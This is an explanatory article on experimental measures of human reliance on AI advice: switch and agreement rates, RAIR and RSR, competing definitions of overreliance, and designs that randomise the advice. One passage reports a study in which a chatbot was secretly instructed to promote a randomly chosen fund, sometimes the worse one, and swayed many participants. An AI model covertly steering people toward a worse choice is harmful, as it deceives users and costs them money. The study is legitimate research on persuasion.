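# How experiments measure reliance on AI advice: switch rates, weight of advice, delegation, investment games and stakes

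## What an advice experiment records and when reliance counts as appropriate

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. For example, a model rates a loan application as likely to default, and a bank employee grants or refuses the loan. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, which may be to adopt it, move towards it, ignore it, or hand over the task altogether. Psychologists and computer scientists measure reliance in experiments where they control the advice and usually know the right answer, so they can see when people follow good advice and when they follow bad advice. Overreliance is following advice that one should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice that one should have followed. Researchers use "should" in two senses here, and the same decision can be appropriate in one sense and inappropriate in the other.

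### The judge-advisor experiment

The basic design comes from research on advice between humans. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, in which one participant (the judge) makes the decision and another (the advisor) only gives an opinion. Psychologists had already written extensively about groups of equals and about individuals judging alone. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that neither body of research fitted the common case of someone who takes medical, legal or financial advice and is then solely responsible for the decision.

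In each trial, the judge sees a question and forms an opinion independently. The judge then sees the advisor's opinion and either keeps or revises their initial opinion. The final answer counts as the outcome.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies of advice from 2006 to 2020, 81.8% of which used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, participants answer a set of quantitative questions, see the answers of one or more anonymous peers, and revise their estimates, all within minutes. They usually cannot choose whether to get advice. The design therefore measures how people use advice they are given, but it is a poor guide to whether they would have sought it.

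Treffenstädt complains that many studies reduce the advisor to a series of computer-generated numbers, or to answers that other people gave in earlier experiments. This is a defect for anyone interested in the social side of advice, but it also meant that an AI could replace the advisor with little change to the procedure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments with AI advisors surged around 2020 and typically used models that predict a single label, such as "default" or "no default". Because a person can accept or reject a label whole, reliance on it is much easier to score than reliance on a long conversation with a chatbot.

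### Trust and reliance

Trust differs from reliance, although many researchers take the simpler approach of asking people whether they trust the AI. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers that reported experiments on trust in AI. Only 22 defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. All 11 treated trust as an attitude, which other people cannot directly observe. Drawing also on the social sciences, Vereschak and colleagues add two conditions for that attitude to count as trust. The person must be vulnerable, meaning that the decision could turn out badly for them, and must have positive expectations, meaning that they think a bad outcome is unlikely.

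Their example is a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient may trust the doctor but be unable to afford the treatment, or may follow the advice without trusting the doctor because there is no other option. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention users who have to rely on a system they do not trust much. So a high rate of following advice is weak evidence of trust, and reporting high trust on a questionnaire is weak evidence that someone will follow advice. Reliance also doesn't require vulnerability. A participant with nothing to lose can still rely on advice, though they might act differently if something were at risk.

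The literature uses its terms inconsistently. In one part of their survey, Vereschak and colleagues define reliance as following a recommendation, and in another as asking for one, with "compliance" taking the other meaning each time. Anyone comparing papers has to check which act the researchers counted.

### When the advice appears

Experiments on AI advice come in two main forms. In a sequential design, the participant gives an initial answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer, as in the original judge-advisor procedure. In a concurrent design, the advice appears with the task and the participant answers once.

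Vereschak and colleagues found 46 studies that presented the advice straight away (a concurrent procedure) and 14 that asked for a decision first (a sequential one). In a handful of others, participants could request advice, or more of it, which lets researchers count the requests. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and found that 20 used a sequential procedure and 4 a concurrent one, with some using both. Practice has probably shifted, but part of the difference arises because Raees and Papangelis included only experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, several of which require an initial answer.

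Asking people for their decision both before and after they see the advice helps distinguish influence from coincidence. If a bank employee would have refused a loan anyway and the AI also recommends refusal, the final decision matches the advice even though the advice may not have changed it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier studies for inferring reliance from a single AI-supported decision without recording what the person thought beforehand.

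Asking participants for an answer both before and after the advice has drawbacks too. Outside the laboratory, people rarely receive a recommendation after they have made up their minds, and in the Vereschak survey, the recommendation appeared immediately in all seven papers that tested working prototypes. People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it, so the procedure itself could lower reliance.

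An experiment on human advice gives some evidence on that worry. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. In one study, students wrote down their own estimate before seeing five others, and their final estimates were off by 76.2 calories on average. In a second study, students saw six other people's estimates and answered only once, and the average error was 76.0. Comparison groups in both studies saw a letter in place of the food's name, so they could not form their own opinion, and their average error was only about 66. Apparently people who know what the question is about form an opinion whether or not anyone asks for it, and then give it too much weight.

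That is mildly reassuring for sequential designs, but the two figures come from separate groups of 34 and 45 students, and two groups can have equal errors while using advice differently. The task also involved numbers and several human advisors, so an initial answer may still make a difference when one AI recommends "yes" or "no".

### Eight kinds of trial

For a question with two possible answers, a sequential experiment records whether the initial answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were right in each trial. A three-digit code gives these results in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a 011 trial, the person starts out wrong, the AI is right, and the person ends up right. Raees and Papangelis set out all eight possible patterns. The table below applies the code to an invented set of 100 trials.

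| Pattern | What happened | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Person and AI both wrong; person stays wrong | 10 |
| 001 | Person and AI both wrong; person changes to the right answer | 0 |
| 010 | Person wrong, AI right; person keeps the wrong answer | 10 |
| 011 | Person wrong, AI right; person changes to the right answer | 20 |
| 100 | Person right, AI wrong; person changes to the wrong answer | 6 |
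| 101 | Person right, AI wrong; person keeps the right answer | 4 |
| 110 | Person and AI both right; person changes to the wrong answer | 0 |
| 111 | Person and AI both right; person stays right | 50 |

The person alone is right in 60 trials, the AI in 80, and the person with the AI's advice in 74. The advice helps, but the person would have done better by following the AI every time. The person's initial answer differs from the AI's in 40 trials, and the AI is right in 30 of those. Someone who chose the right side in every disagreement would be right in 90 trials. That is the maximum for anyone choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong in the other ten.

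For simplicity, the example has no trials in which the person changes their answer after the AI's advice agreed with it (001 and 110), though real data may contain some.

In six of the 16 trials where the advice and the final answer were both wrong, the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the other ten, the person had already chosen the same wrong answer before seeing any advice. A concurrent design records no first digit, so a researcher with the same final answers couldn't tell these cases apart and might well count all 16 as overreliance.

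The code works less well when a question has more than two answers. The person and the AI can then give different wrong answers, so 000 covers both people who switched to the AI's wrong answer and people who kept their own.

### Two meanings of "appropriate"

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) distinguish two standards that other researchers tend to conflate. Under outcome-graded reliance, it is appropriate to follow AI advice that turns out to be right and reject advice that turns out to be wrong. Under strategy-graded reliance, it is appropriate to follow the AI if one could expect it to do better than the person, regardless of whether its advice turns out to be right.

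The outcome and strategy standards can classify the same decision differently. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, and the AI rates both as unlikely to default. A bank employee follows the advice and lends to both. One applicant repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, the employee relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second, although nothing in the files could have told the applicants apart. By the strategy standard, both decisions must be classified the same way, and both were appropriate if the AI was better at assessing such files than the employee.

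The score for the same 100 trials can be very different depending on the standard used. Under the outcome standard, the person relied appropriately in 74 trials, the same 74 in which the final answer was right. When there are only two possible answers, a person can end up right only by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so the score under this standard is the same as accuracy.

To apply the strategy standard, suppose the person knew only that the AI is right 80% of the time and that they themselves are right 60% of the time, and had no information about the particular case. Their better bet was then to follow the AI whenever they disagreed. The six trials coded 100, which the outcome standard counts as overreliance, become appropriate because following the AI was the better bet, even though its answer was wrong. The four trials coded 101, in which the person kept a right answer,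 become underreliance. Only the ten trials coded 010 count as underreliance on both standards.

But the person may have known more than that. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera with automatic exposure, which usually works but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it when they recognise a snowy scene. If the person similarly recognised the four 101 trials as ones where the AI was likely to be wrong, then sticking with their first answer was the right strategy as well as correct. The three digits don't show whether this happened. A researcher who wants to apply the strategy standard has to specify what information was available and what the best use of it would have been. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task.

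Outcome grading needs only an answer key, and researchers still use it. In two-answer tasks, the standards agree in one respect: over many trials, a person who always takes the better bet can also expect the highest outcome-graded score. But a higher score does not necessarily mean better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice in four formats, from a single overall recommendation to one with explanations and separate advice for each type of input. Appropriate reliance, graded by outcome, rose from 61.8% with the plainest format to 66.9% with the fullest. It rose because participants followed the AI more often, and the AI was right on 75% of trials. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the case would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups.

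When a task has many possible answers, people can score well on outcome-graded reliance and still often be wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 categories and an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people recognise perfectly when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, and Blake, who is 50% accurate, both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise work the problem out themselves. Avery can expect to be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, because rejecting wrong advice counts as appropriate even if the person's own answer is also wrong. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should either grade the strategy or drop the term "appropriate reliance" and report how well the person and AI perform together. Reporting performance is easier,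 but accuracy alone does not show whether a poor result came from following the AI too much or too little.

### Five families of measure

Researchers measure reliance on AI advice in five ways. Switching measures count how often people give up their own answer for the AI's when the two differ, and some count helpful and harmful switches separately. Weighting measures apply to numerical estimates and divide how far a person moves towards the AI's number by the distance between that number and the person's first estimate. In delegation experiments, people decide whether to hand a task to the AI before they see its answer. In investment games and betting tasks, participants stake money on how much the AI will give back or on whether it will be right. Finally, some experimenters vary how much people can gain or lose on the same task and compare how much they rely on the AI.

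## Agreement and switch rates for categorical answers

When a question has a fixed set of answers, such as granting or refusing a loan, the simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final answers match the AI's.

agreement rate = trials in which the final answer matches the AI's ÷ all trials

In the 100-trial example, the final answer matches the AI's in 86 trials (50 coded 111, 20 coded 011, 10 coded 000 and 6 coded 100), so the agreement rate is 86%.

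In 60 of those trials, however, the person had chosen the same answer as the AI before seeing any advice. Someone who kept every initial answer would therefore still have an agreement rate of 60%. Suppose a more skilled person and a more accurate AI agreed from the start in 90 trials. That person could ignore the AI and have a 90% agreement rate, which is higher than that of the person in the example, who switched to the AI's answer in most disagreements.

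The switch rate leaves out the trials in which the two agreed from the start.

switch rate = initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

If a person initially disagrees with the AI in 40 trials and changes to the AI's answer in 26 of them, the switch rate is 65%. Calculating it requires a sequential design, in which the person answers once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. The agreement rate doesn't require an initial answer, so it also works with concurrent designs.

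If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, the agreement rate equals the share of initial agreements plus the share of initial disagreements multiplied by the switch rate. In the example, that is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.86. A change in reliance therefore has a smaller effect on the agreement rate than on the switch rate. If the person switched in 75% of disagreements instead of 65%, the agreement rate would rise only from 86% to 90%.

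### One name, several formulas

Dividing the 26 switches by all 100 trials gives 26%, while dividing them by the initial disagreements gives 65%. The literature uses the same name for both measures. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) first defines the "switch fraction" as a share of initial disagreements, but later uses the term for a measure that divides by all the AI's recommendations.

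Researchers also disagree about what counts as a switch. Raees and Papangelis describe a switch in their main text as any change to the initial answer, but the formula in their appendix counts a change only if the person adopts the AI's answer. The two definitions give the same result in the 100-trial example because the person never changed an answer that the AI agreed with. If the person had done so in five of the trials coded 111, counting every change would give 31 switches instead of 26, even though the person moved away from the AI's answer in those five trials. When a question has three or more possible answers, people can also switch to one that neither they nor the AI gave at first.

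In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision before and after a conversation with an AI. Depending on the condition, 38–44% of all participants switched from approval to rejection. The total includes any who rejected from the start and couldn't switch this way, so the figure isn't comparable with a switch rate that covers only initial disagreements.

### The experiment behind both measures

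Campagner and colleagues credit both measures to Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), who defined them in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Yin and colleagues tested whether people follow a model more when told it is accurate. In their first experiment, 1,994 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made predictions about 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, including how one had rated the other, and predicted whether the rater would want a second meeting. They then saw the model's prediction and could revise their own.

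Yin and colleagues told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All participants saw the same predictions. After 20 dates, they were shown their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Participants followed the model more often when they had heard it was highly accurate. Before the feedback screen, stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation in agreement rates and 6.1% of the variation in switch rates. Afterward, these figures fell to 0.7% and 1.4%. When Yin and colleagues compared individual groups after the feedback, they found no significant differences in agreement rates but five in switch rates. The switch rate was probably more sensitive because agreement also depends on how often each person's initial answer matches the model's.

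The two measures can change by different amounts for the same people. In one subgroup, 71 participants had heard that the model was 60% accurate, earned a bonus for correct answers, and had themselves scored between 60% and 80% in the first half. After the feedback, their switch rate rose by 11 percentage points, but their agreement rate rose by only half a point. Their initial answers presumably differed from the model's more often in the second half. Yin and colleagues had randomised which 20 dates came first, but 63% of this subgroup got the same set first, so the two halves were not equally difficult for the group as a whole.

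Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 participants, varied the model's accuracy in the first half, which affected how often people followed it in the second half. When the model had been right only 55% of the time, having originally been told that it was 90% accurate rather than 60% no longer made a significant difference.

Yin and colleagues called both measures "trust", though they record behaviour. Participants' own ratings of their trust showed a similar pattern.

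Researchers have continued to use both measures. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported agreement rates and about as many reported switch rates. These figures understate how common the measures are, since the review excluded studies that used only these measures. In the more recent *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched in 42.9% of initial disagreements. Explaining the AI's suggestion in a bar chart multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 compared with no explanation, and explaining it in text with the same information multiplied them by 6.5. Switch rates are well suited to comparing ways of presenting advice on the same task.

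### What a switch rate leaves out

A switch can make an answer better or worse. In the 100-trial example, the AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements and wrong in ten. The person switches 26 times, 20 times to a right answer and six times to a wrong one, and finishes with 74% accuracy. A second person who also switched 26 times, but only when the AI was right, would reach 86%. A third who switched in all ten cases where the AI was wrong and in 16 where it was right would reach 66%. All three have a switch rate of 65% and an agreement rate of 86%.

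The overall switch rate also depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with people. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one part of the experiment, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They switched in 43.6% of these cases overall, 59% when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. The AI was right in nearly two thirds of the disagreements. If it had been right in only half, the same two rates would have produced an overall rate of about 38%. Two studies can therefore report different overall rates even if each of these two rates is the same in both. The measures RAIR and RSR avoid this problem by counting good and bad switches separately.

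Switch rates are also hard to measure when the AI is accurate, because people may rarely disagree with it. Kokje and colleagues used a real face-recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Their figures imply that the 3,440 trials in this part of the experiment produced 530 disagreements, or about six per participant, and that the AI was wrong in about two of those six. With six disagreements, one extra switch changes a person's switch rate by 17 percentage points. A person who never disagrees has no switch rate. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had only 206 usable disagreements from 27 participants.

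Researchers can get more disagreements by choosing harder questions or adding more wrong advice, but the AI then performs differently from the system they wanted to study. Kokje and colleagues kept the model's real error rate and accepted that some comparisons involving wrong advice might lack statistical power.

Switch rates also miss changes in confidence. Suppose a bank employee is inclined to refuse a loan but unsure, and the AI also recommends refusal. The employee may now feel certain and skip a further check of the applicant's income. The advice has changed what the employee does, but the trial counts as an initial agreement and is excluded from the switch rate. Campagner and colleagues therefore define an AI's influence to include making people more or less confident in an answer they keep. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020),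 in which participants' certainty moved towards the AI's judgement on a seven-point scale.

Measuring a change in confidence requires a rating before and after the advice. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 for both their initial and final predictions. Kokje and colleagues asked for a rating only after a disagreement and only for the final answer, so we can't tell from their data whether anyone became more confident. We can tell that some people switched without much conviction, because participants who correctly adopted the AI's answer were no more confident than those who ended up with a wrong answer.

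In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). One group may therefore have a lower switch rate than another simply because its members were more confident before they saw the advice.

### Does asking for an initial answer change reliance?

Asking for an initial answer seemed to make little difference in the calorie-estimation experiments described earlier, but those used numerical estimates and human advice. Kokje and colleagues tested this more directly for yes-or-no questions and AI advice.

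Kokje and colleagues had each of their 86 participants judge 40 pairs of faces without advice, 40 with the AI's answer on screen from the start (concurrent advice), and 40 using the procedure described above, where participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from their own (conditional advice). The researchers varied the order of the three blocks and which face pairs appeared in each.

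Participants agreed with the AI's advice in 44% of the trials in which it appeared under the conditional procedure, and in 89% under the concurrent one. These figures cover different kinds of trial, so the gap doesn't show that answering first made people much less willing to follow the AI. The conditional procedure showed advice only when participants had just reached the opposite conclusion, whereas the concurrent figure includes all the easy pairs on which they would have agreed with the AI anyway.

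The comparison looks different when it includes every trial. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the AI's, calculated from the percentages Kokje and colleagues report.

| Answers matching the AI's | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer, before any advice | 89.4% | 25.6% | 84.6% |
| Final answer, concurrent advice | 94.0% | 28.3% | 89.0% |
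| Final answer, conditional advice | 95.7% | 37.6% | 91.3% |

Participants who had answered first ended up agreeing with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues found significant differences in accuracy in both cases. With only two possible answers, these are also differences in agreement.

The initial answers suggest what the same people would have said without help. They differed from the AI's in 15.4% of trials. With concurrent advice, the final answers differed in 11.0%, so the advice seems to have removed a little over a quarter of the disagreements. Under the conditional procedure, it removed 44%.

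Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice has the potential to reduce overreliance, though they acknowledge that agreement was higher under the conditional procedure when all trials were counted. Their conclusion doesn't fit their data for that procedure, where participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8% of all trials, compared with 2.1% when advice was shown from the start (the concurrent condition). In about two thirds of the trials behind the 2.8%, participants had chosen the wrong answer themselves and never saw any advice. But participants in the concurrent condition would presumably have made many of those mistakes without advice too.

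So this experiment provides no evidence that giving an initial answer makes people stick to it. That may not apply to ordinary sequential designs, which show the advice in every trial. Kokje and colleagues told participants that they would see the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, so its appearance alone alerted them to a disagreement. Participants also got a second look at the faces, which could have changed some answers regardless of the advice.

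*First Impressions* (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction with AI summaries of customer reviews. People agreed with a summary more when they saw it before the reviews, and often did not revise their opinion when they saw it afterwards. But by then they had read the reviews as well as formed an opinion, which gave them good reason to pay less attention to the summary. The effect of asking people for their own opinion first probably depends on what else they know when they see the advice.

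### Randomising the advice instead

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing two groups instead of asking for an initial answer. One group answers without advice and the other answers the same questions with it. Suppose 40% of the unadvised group disagree with the AI on some question, but only 14% of the advised group do. If the groups are otherwise alike, the advice changed the answers of 26 of every 40 people who would have disagreed, or 65%. This is the same as the switch rate in the 100-trial example.

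*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method for datasets that lack initial answers. It calculates the rate for each question, then averages the rates separately for right and wrong advice. If everyone in the unadvised group already agrees with the AI, the paper sets the rate to zero. This lowers the average, because it treats questions on which no one could switch to the AI's answer as if people had rejected the advice. The paper also sets the rate to zero when it would be negative, which happens when the advised group agrees with the AI less than the unadvised group does. Small groups will sometimes produce such results by chance, and setting them to zero raises the average.

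When advice comes from a real model, the questions it gets wrong may be harder or otherwise unusual. People may therefore respond differently to right and wrong advice because the questions differ, even in an experiment that compares people with and without advice. An experimenter can solve this by choosing at random which answer the AI recommends.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used an investment decision in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants first chose how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, with a minimum of 15. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%.

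The better fund depended on the amount invested, not on how the index performed. Fund A was better below about 67 units per period, and fund B was better above that. Someone investing 45 units per period had 43 left after fund A's first fee and kept 91% of what those grew into, which was equivalent to investing 39.1 units without fees. Fund B left the equivalent of 37.8. For someone investing 100 units, the figures were 89.2 for fund A and 91.2 for fund B. Participants' pay depended on the result, but the better choice was hard to see, and of 300 people who received no advice, 63.7% chose it.

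Another 600 people had to consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini before choosing. Greubel and colleagues instructed it to promote either fund A or fund B, picked at random, and did not tell participants about the instruction. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% of participants chose that fund. When it promoted the worse one, 34.4% chose the better fund.

The experiment measures influence by the difference between these two figures, 52.8 percentage points. Because chance decided which fund the chatbot promoted, the two groups should have been alike in every other respect, including what they would have chosen on their own. The difference therefore estimates the share of people who would choose whichever fund the chatbot recommended, minus the share who would choose whichever fund it didn't. An agreement rate would be misleading. Participants chose the promoted fund 87.2%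 of the time when it was the better one, but most people would have chosen that fund anyway.

The same measure can be used to compare advisors. The gap was 54.8 points when Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as a service of the participant's bank and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice, which was not significantly different from the earlier gap. It was 31.3 points when the advisors were other participants, who earned a commission if the investor picked the fund they were promoting.

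The results also show why it is useful to randomise which fund the chatbot promotes. Among people who had invested at least 67 units, for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice. This rose only to 95.0% when the chatbot promoted fund B, but fell to 48.4% when it promoted fund A. These people were easy to influence, but an experiment in which the AI always gave good advice would have shown little effect, because most of them chose correctly without it.

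Randomly assigning advice also has drawbacks. Researchers have to give some people bad recommendations, which would be hard to justify with real patients or savings. The comparison measures only the effect on a group, so it can't identify which of the people who chose the better fund after the chatbot promoted it would have chosen it anyway. A chatbot instructed to argue for the worse option may also be more persuasive than one that recommends it by mistake, or its errors may be easier or harder to notice. The 52.8 points measure this chatbot's influence on this decision, and a model that errs by accident could have more or less influence.

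## Counting good and bad switches separately

When a question has two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. A researcher with an answer key can divide the disagreements into those where switching to the AI's answer helps and those where it hurts. In the 100-trial example, the AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements and the person is right in the other 10.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) scores each group separately, as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Campagner and colleagues trace both scores to a 2022 paper by several of the same researchers.

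RAIR = wrong initial answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong initial answers that met right advice

RSR = right initial answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right initial answers that met wrong advice

In the example, the person corrects 20 of 30 wrong answers and keeps 4 of 10 right ones, so RAIR is 0.67 and RSR is 0.40. The 65% switch rate is the weighted average of a 67% rate in the 30 disagreements where the AI is right and a 60% rate in the 10 where it is wrong.

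Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, but neither means much alone. Someone who never switches has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, someone who always switches has the reverse, and someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement can expect 0.5 on both. In each case the expected scores add up to 1, because the person is no more likely to switch when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The difference between those two switch rates is the important measure. For the person in the example, it is only seven percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero when the RSR is based on ten trials. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, it was 43 points, with a RAIR of 0.59 and an RSR of 0.84.

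### Rates that ignore the initial answer

An older pair of measures uses only the advice and the final answer.

overreliance rate = wrong advice that the final answer matches ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice that the final answer does not match ÷ all right advice

In the example, the AI is wrong in 20 trials and the person ends up with its wrong answer in 16 of them, which is an overreliance rate of 80%. The AI is right in the other 80 trials and the person ends up with a different answer in ten of them, which is an underreliance rate of 12.5%. The person keeps a wrong answer in a third of the disagreements where the AI is right, even though the two rates suggest someone who accepts nearly everything the AI says.

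The underreliance rate is low because its denominator includes 50 trials in which the person already had the right answer and had no reason to reject the advice. The overreliance rate is high because it includes ten trials in which the person had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI. Someone who never looked at the advice would still have an overreliance rate of 50% and an underreliance rate of 37.5%.

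The older rates therefore mix reliance with skill. Suppose a second person also gives up right answers in 60% of cases but starts out right in 15 of the 20 trials with wrong advice, instead of ten. This person ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 14 trials (five from the start and nine after switching). The overreliance rate is then 70%, lower than the first person's, even though both respond to wrong advice in the same way. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason to separate the cases, which is that it matters whether the AI's advice caused a person's error or the person would have made it anyway.

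The older rates are still useful. They work with concurrent designs, and a hospital may want to know how many of the AI's errors remain after a doctor's review. In the example, 16 out of 20 do.

"Overreliance" can refer to any of several rates. Raees and Papangelis describe the older measure in their main text, but the formula in their appendix counts only the right answers that people gave up and divides that number by all initial disagreements.

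| Definition of overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match wrong advice, as a share of all wrong advice | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Right answers given up, as a share of right initial answers that met wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Right answers given up, as a share of all initial disagreements | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |

### Three ways to label the same trials

Raees and Papangelis found three approaches to appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took the dominance view, from a 2023 paper by Cabitza and colleagues. The digits again stand for the initial answer, the advice and the final answer.

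| Pattern | Trials | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | 10 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | 20 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 100 | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
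| 101 | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the traditional view, whether reliance is appropriate depends on the outcome. Of the 26 trials in the example that ended in a wrong answer, 16 count as overreliance and ten as underreliance. The appropriateness view excludes the 60 trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if the person keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. The researchers also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when the person abandons an answer that the AI shared.

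The dominance view keeps all eight patterns and classifies each by whether the outcome was good and whether the person leaned toward the AI or toward their own judgment. It calls switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "beneficial over-reliance", although RAIR counts the same switch as a success.

Of the 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 an overreliance rate, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 an underreliance rate. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers somewhat neglect underreliance, and these counts support this.

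Five studies reported accuracy after initial disagreement, which puts the good outcomes from both groups of disagreements into one figure.

accuracy after initial disagreement = right final answers after an initial disagreement ÷ all initial disagreements

In the example, this is (20 + 4) ÷ 40, or 60%. The measure is convenient, but it also depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. Here, someone who always switched to the AI's answer would score 75% without using any judgement, and someone who never switched would score 25%.

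### Explanations and fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues used RAIR and RSR to test whether explanations help people use advice. They analysed data from 199 online participants, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake before and after seeing the AI's verdict. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI most. Participants earned a fixed €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct answer.

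The AI could classify 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers picked the 16 so that it was right on half. With a representative selection, each participant would have seen only about two wrong verdicts, too few to measure RSR. Even with eight right and eight wrong verdicts, each person's RAIR and RSR were each based on roughly four trials, because participants were right on about 55% of reviews before the advice.

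Explanations raised the average RAIR from 0.30 to 0.39, a difference right at the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.69, but the change was not significant. Participants in both groups rated their trust in the AI almost the same.

Participants without explanations switched in 30% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 28% when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the resulting RSR of 0.72 as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but the similar switch rates suggest that they kept most of their right answers because they rarely switched. With explanations, the rates were 39% and 31%, a gap of 8 percentage points rather than 2.

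The paper also argues that explanations did more than make people switch more often, because more switching alone would have lowered RSR significantly. This argument is weak too. RSR fell by 2.4 points, and the reported test implies a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the true drop could be as large as the rise in RAIR.

The accuracy figures are better evidence. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points in the group with explanations and lowered it by 1.6 points in the group without, and the difference between these changes was significant. The AI was right less often than the participants on these 16 reviews, so switching more often at random would have lowered their accuracy. The explanations therefore probably helped people choose when to switch, though not by much.

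Besides the two scores, Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a yes-or-no outcome. People achieve it if they do better with the advice than both they and the AI do alone. Neither group achieved it, because neither did significantly better with the advice than without it.

### From reliance to accuracy

RAIR and RSR each affect accuracy in proportion to the number of trials they are calculated from. In the example, both the person and the AI were right from the start in 50 trials, so the person's final number of right answers is 50 + (30 × RAIR) + (10 × RSR) = 50 + 20 + 4 = 74. Raising RAIR by 0.1 would add three right answers, while raising RSR by 0.1 would add only one. To beat the AI's 80 right answers with RSR still at 0.40, the person would have to correct 27 of the 30 wrong answers instead of 20.

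This calculation requires the answer each participant gave before seeing the AI's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what researchers can learn without that initial answer. They prefer concurrent designs, in which participants see the advice alongside the task. When they reanalysed an image-labelling experiment by Tejeda and others (2022), they found that participants who answered before seeing the advice followed the AI less and were less accurate than those who saw it from the start.

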